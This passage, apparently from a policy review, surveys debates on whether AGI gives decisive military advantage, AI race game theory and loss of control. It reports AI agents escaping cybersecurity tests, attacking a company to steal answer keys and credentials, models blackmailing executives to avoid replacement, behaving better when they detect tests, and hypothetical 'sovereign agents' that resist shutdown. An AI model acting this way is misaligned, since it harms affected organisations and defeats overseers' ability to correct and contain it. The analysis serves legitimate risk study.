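The conversion argument has two weaknesses. It applies least to software, because a new drone needs a factory but a state could use a newly discovered flaw in an enemy's power grid the same day. Slow institutions can also hurt the defender as much as the attacker. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. By then, the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. An adversary would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, but a navy that takes decades to replace its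 submarines would struggle to respond.

### Nuclear weapons as an equalizer

In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon makes the most detailed argument that rivals could offset AGI. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. This is why North Korea, with 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. If a hundredfold economic advantage can't overcome a nuclear deterrent, Fearon sees no reason an advantage from AGI would.

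To avoid nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to have a nearly perfect defense.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. To illustrate with numbers that are not Fearon's, a strike that needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would succeed only 37 percent of the time. A more intelligent AI would help the planners, but it couldn't supply data from tests that were never run. The defender can also add decoys, or choose among options by a private coin toss, whose result an AI couldn't predict.

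A perfect defense would have to do more than shoot down missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that missile defenses can't stop, and a state that feared for its deterrent could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon considers the objection that AGI might detect all the smuggling too. He replies that if analysts may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no policy can be shown to work, and racing to get such a power would be foolish because nobody could trust their own government with it.

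Even against nuclear-armed states, AGI could bring a long series of smaller victories, and it could be decisive against the many countries that have no nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A state facing conquest will accept a very high risk of nuclear war, but it won't credibly threaten one over a trade rule or a distant island. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case in which better targeting could matter.

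An intelligence recursion might also not leave a state enough time to air-gap its command system, build decoys and hide weapons. Fearon acknowledges that delays could matter in conventional war, and is unsure whether a state could find all of its enemy's cyber operations while shutting down the enemy's military networks. He wrote before the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked companies. Those incidents make a large advantage in cyberattack easier to imagine, though a company's servers are much easier to hack than an isolated nuclear command system.

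Fearon concludes that a decisive weapon or a sudden shift in world power, the first two of Mitre and Predd's five problems, is too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attacks. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Practitioners ranked this concern highest in the 2026 survey, and Fearon sees it as a possible reason for the United States and China to cooperate.

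### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that superintelligence could be decisive, but they oppose a race to build it. They reject the Manhattan Project-style program that the U.S.-China commission recommended. They argue that China could see the program's facility from space and would not wait passively for the United States either to dominate China or to lose control of the AI.

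They propose deterrence through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would know that a bid for AI dominance would lead its rivals to sabotage the project. Their options form a ladder:

1. Spies learn about the project through its staff's messages and devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade the training of the model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data center's cooling or power.
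4. Missiles or other weapons strike the data center or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defending an AI project against sabotage is impractical. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and insiders could still compromise it. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

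The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters states from seeking AI dominance. This is hard to check because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so secret sabotage can look like bad luck. That makes secret sabotage attractive to the saboteur but a poor deterrent, since a state that doesn't know it was attacked learns nothing from the attack.

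Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, treats such attacks as the main way an AGI race could lead to war. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that leaders may attack if they expect a rival to gain a permanent lead, and that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than whether they are right. But he adds that China might prefer to let the Americans finish, then copy the result and put it to better use. China would then have no reason to sabotage an American project, so the threat behind MAIM would be weak.

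Mueller describes three ways a state can prevent attacks on its AI industry: protect the industry so that attacks seem likely to fail, threaten retaliation so that an attacker expects to lose more than it gains, or offer benefits that make peace more attractive. Protection is expensive and may slow the AI work itself. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and it has to go beyond damaging the attacker's own AI industry, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept that loss in exchange for damaging a rival's more advanced industry. Benefits seem hard to arrange between Washington and Beijing, but Mueller thinks they are worth considering.

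Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base a national strategy largely on protection. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate, so the enemy gains little by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They don't aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Their strategy is useful partly because officials can adopt it without deciding whether AGI would be decisive. Resilience would give the country time if AGI proved decisive, and would still leave it with stronger data centers and networks if not, though it may have paid too much for them.

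Others at RAND give similar advice. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the competition is partly a long-term contest to accumulate benefits, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, which would make managing risk well a way to get ahead.

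In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states can misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing itself is the danger, because it already leads companies to cut corners on safety. His evidence suggests that competitors under pressure would be reluctant to provide the openness Kreps's proposal requires. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, doubt that ordinary arms control can work, because inspectors could hardly tell military AI from civilian AI without seeing a country's secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizably different, for example through separate hardware or watermarks.

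### A two-state game

The belief that AGI is decisive can produce a race even between states that would both prefer to avoid one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China as players who would grow most by cooperating but get stuck sabotaging each other. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, present mutual sabotage as a source of stability.

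The following game is a simpler illustration with invented numbers. Two states each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back.

- If only one races, it gains V and the other loses V.
- If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, so the expected gain is zero.
- Each racer pays a cost of 1.
- Racing also risks a disaster. The expected loss to each state is 2 if one races and 4 if both do.

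The table gives the expected result for state A. State B faces the same choices.

| A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| V = 10: A holds back | 0 | −12 |
| V = 10: A races | 7 | −5 |
| V = 2: A holds back | 0 | −4 |
| V = 2: A races | −1 | −5 |

Whatever the other state does, racing adds V to a state's expected payoff by improving its position, and subtracts 3 (1 directly and 2 through the extra risk of disaster). Each state therefore does better by racing only when V is above 3. When V is 2, both hold back. When V is 10, both race and end up at −5, although they could have had 0 if both had held back.

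Few people are certain about V. Suppose a government thinks AGI is decisive (V = 10) with probability p and otherwise a modest benefit (V = 2). The average value is 2 + 8p, which exceeds 3 when p is more than 12.5 percent. Someone who gave each of the four premises for decisive advantage a 60 percent chance would put p at about 13 percent and race, while at 50 percent each, p would be about 6 percent and they would hold back. In this game, the case for racing can therefore hold even if decisive advantage is very unlikely.

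The result also depends on the size of the disaster losses. If they were 8 and 16 instead of 2 and 4, racing would make sense only if p were above 87.5 percent. A skeptic who wants restraint can therefore argue either that AGI is less decisive than people think or that rushing to build it is more dangerous than they think.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less hopeful result about restraint. In their model, exactly one country gets AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either country rushes, both pay the same disaster cost, c, whether one rushed or both did. When only one country rushes, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Rushing is then the better choice in every case if

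(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, both countries rush if c is below 2. If c is above 2, mutual caution and a mutual rush are both stable. Once a rival is rushing, the danger exists anyway, so a country that holds back only lowers its own chance of winning. In the simpler game, a second racer adds to the danger, so each country has a reason to hold back even when the other doesn't. Governments would need to know which assumption is more accurate.

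If Abraham and colleagues are right about the danger, each country needs good evidence that the other is being cautious, which requires verification and regular contact. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version of the game in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Cooperation is therefore harder when countries believe AGI is near, even if their views of its value stay the same. In Root's model, by contrast, repeated play made the competition worse, so whether repetition helps depends on the model's setup.

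All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker that knows the payoffs. Still, players in the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues described behaved somewhat as the models predict. Those who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to take risks with China.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

No security analyst seems to have clearly changed their view on this question after 2023. Any change is hard to trace, partly for lack of a starting point, since O'Shaughnessy's article didn't consider whether AGI would be decisive for the state that had it. The few analysts who had commented earlier mostly kept their views. Paul Scharre said in both 2023 and 2025 that using a technology well matters more than getting it first. Mueller's 2025 emphasis on what leaders believe led naturally to the resilience strategy he co-wrote in 2026.

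Jim Mitre's later work is compatible with his earlier concern about "wonder weapons". In February 2025 he and Predd put them first on their list of problems, but Mitre had only ever said that such a weapon was possible. That July he co-wrote an article titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, and in September he and his co-editors called Fearon's chapter "a powerful work of strategic sobriety". He may have thought a wonder weapon unlikely but still worth planning for, and he could publish Fearon's criticism without agreeing with it.

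CNAS's reports don't show a change either, because different people wrote them. Bill Drexel's April 2025 report warned that even nearly equal AI capabilities in the United States and China would be hazardous. Stokes's report the following year focuses on the limits of a lead in AI, which is compatible with Drexel's warning. None of the leaders OpenAI's researchers interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security.

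The argument became much more precise. In 2024 Aschenbrenner asserted that superintelligence would upend deterrence. By 2026 readers could compare that claim with Fearon's account of what a first strike would require and Sytsma's conditions for a lead to grow. RAND produced or supported most of this work, which reflects the funding and attention that AGI received there.

Reasoning models and agents had little effect on this dispute because its main participants had already set aside the question of when AGI would arrive. Stokes assumes AGI, and Fearon says that his conclusions don't depend much on its timing. Evidence about how AI is converted into military power would bear more directly on their arguments. If AI cut the time between designing a weapon and fielding it from ten years to one, the delay Stokes describes would shrink. If an exercise showed that AI could reliably track missile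 submarines, Fearon's conclusions would be harder to defend.

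## Whether loss of control is a security problem

A state gains no power from an AI it cannot control. Jacob Stokes and Jim Mitre both listed loss of control among the things AGI could bring. In 2017, the JASON scientists had dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI. By the end of 2026, security analysts regularly wrote about loss of control, but they used the phrase to mean at least five different things.

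### Five senses of losing control

1. An accident in a deployed system. A machine that people rely on fails and does harm. In 1991 a software error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives this as a case of ordinary unreliability, along with the allied aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003.
2. Gradual surrender of decisions. People let AI make more and more choices until they no longer oversee it in any meaningful way, although no system has broken a rule.
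3. An agent acting outside its permitted limits. An AI agent does something its developers or users had ruled out, such as attacking a real company during a test. People can still stop it.
4. Irreversible loss of control. People can no longer correct or stop the AI, whatever they try.
5. Human extinction.

An analyst can accept the first three and reject the last, because extinction requires much more to be true. A bug is enough to cause an accident, and people may surrender decisions to an AI just because they are busy or trust it. An agent has to be capable and badly contained to escape a test, but its owner can still turn off the computers it runs on. The loss of control is irreversible only if the AI can also survive a determined effort to remove it. For everyone to die, the AI would also need a way to kill people in every part of the world, and would have to do so in pursuit of a goal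 or as a side effect.

Many practitioners seem to hold this kind of mixed position. As a group, respondents to the 2026 survey thought AI was far more likely to operate outside human control than to cause extinction.

The milder problems can also lead to an irreversible loss of control. A government that handed its budget, courts and early-warning systems to AI over thirty years might be unable to take them back, even if no AI agent had ever escaped containment.

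Writers often confuse loss of control with deliberate misuse, which is a separate danger. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes how researchers prompted a drug-design model to reward toxicity, which it normally penalized. Within six hours, the model had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Nobody had lost control of the model, because it did what its users asked.

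### How the subject reached security analysts

The worry about losing control of AI predates ChatGPT. A CNAS report (2018) for the national-security community grouped AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things that one country might accidentally release, harming another. It recommended shared reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties.

More detailed work followed in 2025. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) treated loss of control as a problem for emergency planners. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that named loss of control as something the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) listed the bill and California's Senate Bill 53 as signs of policymakers' growing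 interest. Stix and colleagues were already familiar with the subject, since they work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers an AI system that acts against its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, subverts attempts to shut it down, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in ways that harm humanity. A senator could therefore vote for the bill while believing only that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions.

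*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) used a narrower definition, a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. It also separated losing control *to* AI, when people cede decisions or cannot resist ceding them, from losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards. All three writers work at IST, and Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who was a senior director on the National Security Council staff.

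They compare this to the Soviet Union, where citizens first gave up property and free speech to the party. The system then began to act in ways that nobody in it fully controlled, until its main purpose was to preserve itself.

### IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. An indicator is a behavior that would signal trouble in theory, and an indication is documented evidence that the behavior is occurring. They chose seven indicators:

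- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorized acquisition of resources, such as access permissions;
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal;
- drift, in which a model's good behavior degrades over time.

The warning level depends on where the indications turn up and how bad they are.

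| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
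| 5 | Failed controls, corrections that don't work, and harm at scale |

The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explained that people can still reverse the situation at level 3 but may start to lose that ability at level 4.

The framework suits officials who doubt that AGI is near, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues limited it to existing language models and agents and left out AGI. Kelly's reason for calling the risk a security matter doesn't depend on a race with China. He said in the interview that AI could undermine "human agency itself, regardless of which nation develops it".

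The borrowed method is weaker for AI because it depends on past cases. Intelligence analysts trust an indicator such as the movement of fuel and field hospitals toward a border because they have seen it before real invasions, but nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could cause one, but report that all seven indicators have already appeared. If a behavior is common in models that people still control, seeing it again is little evidence that control is about to fail. The levels are therefore more useful for recording how far a problem has spread than for predicting what comes next.

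### *Off Target* and the agent that learned to go right

In *Off Target*, published on 24 March 2026, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue for treating misalignment as a problem in its own right. They define misalignment as an AI system's pursuit of unintended objectives.

Their clearest example is an agent that learned to run through obstacle courses in a simple game. Its designers wanted it to reach a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. The agent got the coin every time in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right edge. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had distinguished that goal from getting the coin.

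Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in three ways. First, an unreliable system improves as it becomes more capable, whereas a more capable version of this agent would run to the wrong place faster. Second, the flaw can be invisible in testing. Third, errors tend to add up because the system keeps working toward the same wrong end. A military example might be a system that has learned to win battles but takes no account of escalation.

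War makes this problem worse, because combat conditions rarely match those in training and an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions the system wasn't trained for. Withers and colleagues add that military work often requires secrecy, deception and force, which conflict with the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers usually try to instill.

Much of their evidence comes from laboratories. In one set of office simulations, leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. CNAS calls this criticism reasonable but argues that misbehavior in a contrived scenario is still a failure. Test results have also become harder to interpret. On some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. There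 is evidence that models behave better when they detect a test, so a good result may show only that the model detected the test.

In 2023 O'Shaughnessy cited AI's unreliability as a reason to doubt that superintelligence was near. Withers and colleagues treat a related flaw as a reason for the Pentagon to build up its own expertise, since it is already buying the systems. Several of their recommendations make sense even to someone unsure whether a given model is misaligned. For instance, they want agencies to buy from at least two developers and to run exercises that test whether the safeguards would catch a model working against its operators.

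### The summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, loss of control in the third sense moved beyond laboratory scenarios. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, stealing passwords and access keys. Anthropic then disclosed its three cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized attacks in one of its own evaluations. Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed escapes, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that summarizes a later CNAS report.

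Some security writers thought the reaction was too mild. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (7 August 2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal" and called for stronger federal oversight. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) called on lawmakers to examine the systemic failures behind the incidents to inform regulation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December.

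Lawyers found that existing law fits autonomous AI agents badly. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and prosecutors can't identify such a person when an agent attacks a company on its own initiative. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published in War on the Rocks, Csernatoni (2026) worried that the companies still had considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others could examine them.

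None of these proposals depends on AGI, so someone who expects it in 2060 can still want to know who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a company.

### How much the incidents prove

A less alarming explanation of the incidents is that the agents took their assigned work too far. The incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, and developers had told the agents to attack computer systems, so the attacks are not very surprising. People also made mistakes in setting up the tests. After the mix-up over internet access at Anthropic, for example, a model could have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. On this reading, the remedy is better test management.

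Anthropic's three cases were about one in 47,000 test runs, which gives this reading some support. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, where most agents aren't trying to hack anything.

The reply is that a security analyst should care whether containment held, and it did not. Even companies that specialize in AI failed to contain agents during tests they knew to be dangerous, and in some cases they learned of it only later. Soldiers and office workers will give agents vague orders every day, so a system that is safe only when its orders are perfect will not be safe in practice. A rate of one in 47,000 would still mean about 21 cases in a million similar runs. Even if the agents in OpenAI's case were only trying to get a good score, they were misaligned as *Off Target* defines it, because the test's designers wanted to measure the agents' skill and the agents went after the answer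 key instead.

Both sides are right because they mean different things by "loss of control". The agents did act outside their limits, whatever the reason. But the incidents are weak evidence that people are close to losing control permanently. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls the agents in the OpenAI case "rogue" but not "sovereign". It points out that they did not copy their own weights (the model's trained parameters) or look for other computers to run on, which they would have done if they had been trying to survive a shutdown.

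The incidents are also hard to place on IST's scale, which was not designed for controlled tests that cause harm outside the test. They began in controlled tests, which suggests level 1, but they harmed real organizations, which is a sign of level 4. People stopped the agents and could repair the damage, so by Verma's reversibility criterion the incidents belong at level 3 or below.

### The argument of *Sovereign Agents*

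CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* around the end of October 2026. In it, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers distinguish persistent agents from sovereign agents. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews, in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), summarized the next big risk as agents that never stop.

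Taken from the account in Hermes, the argument has six premises. The numbering is not CNAS's.

1. AI agents can get outside human control.
2. An agent outside control could sustain its own hosting, which means keeping its model and a supply of computing power available.
3. It could change its own directives. An agent that can do this as well as sustain its hosting has what CNAS calls minimal sovereignty.
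4. It could go on to acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.
5. A population of agents with these abilities could spread so widely that nobody could switch it off.
6. This is possible already or soon will be.

CNAS concludes that governments and companies should prepare now. It recommends that developers test for these abilities, lawmakers require incident reports, and Congress make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for any harm it causes.

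The summer's events support the first premise, but there is less evidence for the second. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without people, but calls this an emerging prospect. An agent would have to earn or steal more than its computing costs every month while avoiding notice.

The third premise is the most doubtful if it means that an agent would start to seek survival without being told to. The agents that escaped in 2026 stuck to their assigned tasks. However, the argument doesn't require agents to change spontaneously. A person could release an agent with instructions to survive, which the proposal on liability seems to anticipate. And if many copies of an agent differed slightly, those that happened to keep themselves running would be left after a year.

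Whether such a population would be impossible to remove depends on two rates. Suppose that every month it adds *g* new copies for each existing one, and that defenders then remove a share *d* of the total. It shrinks if

(1 + g)(1 − d) < 1.

If the population grows by 10 percent a month, defenders can shrink it by removing a little over 9 percent each month. If it doubles every month, they have to remove more than half. Self-improvement could speed up the growth, and hiding could slow the removal. "Irreversible" in the report's subtitle is therefore a prediction that defenders would not keep up, and better defenses could make it false.

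That explains one of the report's more practical ideas, a joint public and private body like the Conficker Working Group, which brought software companies and internet providers together in 2009 to fight a computer worm. The group kept the worm's makers from using the infected machines, but many of those machines stayed infected for years. Success against sovereign agents might likewise mean containing them without eliminating them.

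Even if all six premises are true, extinction doesn't follow. Agents that nobody can remove might be a permanent nuisance, like organized crime, or something far worse. In September, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggested one of the worse outcomes. His *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) connects AI that answers to no one with the old problem of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately sets off or escalates a conflict between two nuclear powers for its own gain. Such an AI could do this by misleading both governments during a crisis, without having to defeat an army.

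### The Pentagon's ranking of risks

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and states, in words Pete Hegseth had also used in his memo, that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This is the most important official statement on the other side of the question, though it still treats misalignment as a real risk.

The strategy doesn't define alignment, so it is hard to say which risk of imperfect alignment it refers to. According to CNAS, the Pentagon's AI office defines alignment elsewhere as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. By that definition, an imperfectly aligned model could be one that deceives its operators or one that refuses lawful military work. The department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 arose partly from different views of how to handle alignment and reliability.

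Whether the ranking is right can depend on what "losing control" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delay costs the United States $10 billion a year, while moving fast brings a 10 percent yearly chance of an accident costing $20 billion. The expected loss from accidents is $2 billion a year, less than the cost of delay, so moving fast is worth it. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of an irreversible failure costing $5 trillion raises the expected loss by $50 billion, and moving fast is no longer worth it. An official who thinks accidents and runaway test agents are real risks, but doesn't believe in irreversible loss of control, can therefore endorse the strategy consistently.

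In *Off Target*, Withers and colleagues call the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and argue that trust will soon replace capability as the main limit on what armies can do with AI. A commander won't connect a planning system to live forces without confidence in what it will do, so the side with trustworthy systems can use them more fully. That argument works even for a reader who cares only about beating China. But it assumes that an army will hold back a system it can't trust, and the January strategy gives some reason to doubt that.

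The strategy came out six months before OpenAI's disclosure, so it doesn't show what the Pentagon thought afterward.

### How far the change reaches

The 2025 Brookings commentary welcomed policymakers' turn away from existential risk. In September 2026, Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* brought together scholars from across the institution to discuss AI's risks and what regulation they require. Brookings had clearly come to take the subject more seriously within about a year. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also issued a brief on it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

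The two questions in the Brookings title are separate, so a scholar's support for regulation doesn't show whether they take the risk of extinction seriously. One scholar might think extinction very unlikely but want strict rules because of the hacking incidents, while another might take extinction seriously but doubt that any regulator could prevent it.

Withers co-wrote both CNAS papers, which together are the best record of how one security analyst's views changed. The March paper described models copying themselves to outside computers as not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because they lacked the skill, but predicted that this would change. By the end of October, Withers and two other colleagues had written, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The estimate of what AI can do had risen considerably in seven months. But Withers specializes in advanced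 AI and was already worried in March, and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, paid for the March paper.

People who came to the subject from elsewhere in the security field have changed their views mainly about agents that break their limits. They now have real incidents to write about, and they ask for investigations, liability and oversight. Few discuss irreversible loss of control, and hardly any discuss extinction. Panda goes further than most. He wrote in an essay that existing AI systems had crossed important capability thresholds and that their successors would almost certainly have transformative effects. But he subtitled it "Humor me for a second", apparently because he expected readers of a newsletter on nuclear weapons to find the idea far-fetched.

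## Whether AGI is a useful idea for security policy

Someone can expect AI to improve very fast, worry about agents that break out of tests, and still think that security officials should stop talking about AGI. This objection doesn't rest on a forecast, so rapid progress can't refute it by itself. It combines three claims:

- People don't agree on what AGI means.
- AGI might arrive too gradually, or too secretly, for anyone to say when it happened.
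- Officials can plan for the particular things AI can do without deciding whether it is AGI.

A minority of the practitioners in the 2026 survey took a similar view.

### Why the term causes trouble

Definitions of AGI differ in which qualities they require as well as how high they set the bar, so two researchers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that intelligence has both a level and a breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth, so he thinks AGI arrived with those models, as he argued in a 2023 essay he co-wrote. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks today's models still fall short because a truly intelligent system wouldn't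 need to learn from the whole internet.

Defense writing has the same problem. Zweibelson equates AGI with superintelligence, so in his scenario for 2030, AGI produces defenses that stop any incoming missile and nearly a century of progress in some sciences. A reader who takes AGI to mean human-level ability would wonder how it could do this.

Some critics think confusion over what AGI means suits the companies. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions mostly fit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them, and note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge AI researchers to drop AGI as their guiding goal because such a contested concept makes it harder to choose good goals.

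Governments make policy on terrorism without an agreed definition of it, so vagueness alone doesn't make AGI useless as a policy concept. But a policy needs a definition if it requires action when AGI arrives or just before. Proposals about AGI range from a Manhattan Project to preemptive military action to keep anyone from building it, according to the Dispatch commentary that CNAS (2025) republished. If a state threatens to attack before its rival reaches AGI, both states must be able to recognize AGI.

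AGI may be impossible to recognize. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term. If a laboratory did cross the threshold, most armies would not immediately work any differently.

### A model that finds flaws but can't run an office

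A model could find flaws in software better than any human expert but be unable to run an office, because it forgets what colleagues agreed last week and can't tell which of two urgent requests matters more. It wouldn't be AGI under the 2026 survey's definition or OpenAI's, since both require broad ability.

Whether or not the model is AGI, it is an emergency for an official who defends military networks. That official needs to know who has the model, how soon a rival will have one, which systems are exposed and how fast staff can repair them, and the answers are the same either way.

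Arguing about the label could also waste time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival will get a similar model in four months, and that defenders who have the model can fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If they start at once, about 41 percent of the flaws (0.8^4) will still be open when the rival catches up, compared with 80 percent if they first spend three months deciding whether the model is AGI.

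Waiting for AGI is a mistake for a more general reason. If AGI means human-level ability in every domain, its date is the latest of the dates on which AI reaches human level in each one:

T(AGI) = max(T1, T2, …, Tn).

Under a strict definition, AGI arrives only when AI matches people at every task the definition covers, so a planner who waits for AGI cannot be early for any particular danger. If AI matched people at finding software flaws in 2026, at laboratory work in 2029 and at running an office in 2034, AGI could not arrive before 2034. A network defender who waited for AGI before preparing would be eight years late.

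Calling the model AGI would still have some benefits. It would get senior officials' attention and perhaps funding. It would also prompt colleagues to ask what else the model can do, which is useful because the same model may help with many kinds of work.

The main risk of calling a model AGI is that people would infer abilities it lacks. An agency might dismiss the staff who run its logistics, or a rival government might believe that the model could find its submarines and prepare to strike first. But refusing the label is also risky if an agency's emergency plans take effect only for "AGI". Planners do best to describe what the model can do and base their plans on that. American officials came close to doing so in 2026, when they met with companies about the cybersecurity dangers of Anthropic's Mythos.

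### Danzig's case for hurrying

In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former Navy secretary rejected AGI as a guide for policy because he thinks it makes officials act too slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, published by RAND that year, Danzig warned that officials urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity.

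Danzig said AI is "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He did not expect AGI to come like the Messiah and sweep everything else away. Yet officials partly excused their passivity by saying that AGI would change everything. AI was already automating both the repair of software and attacks on it, and whoever used it first would have a large but temporary advantage.

He had seen similar delays. In the 1990s, when he was under secretary of the Navy, he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that no such vaccine was coming.

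Danzig is skeptical about AGI, but he thinks AI could change society as much as the move from feudalism to capitalism did, perhaps in less than a decade. He said the Pentagon knows this and needs "to get out of bed". He wants more AI expertise at senior levels, closer ties with the companies and much more attention to cyber operations. In 2023, by contrast, O'Shaughnessy complained that talk of superintelligence would push officials into drastic measures.

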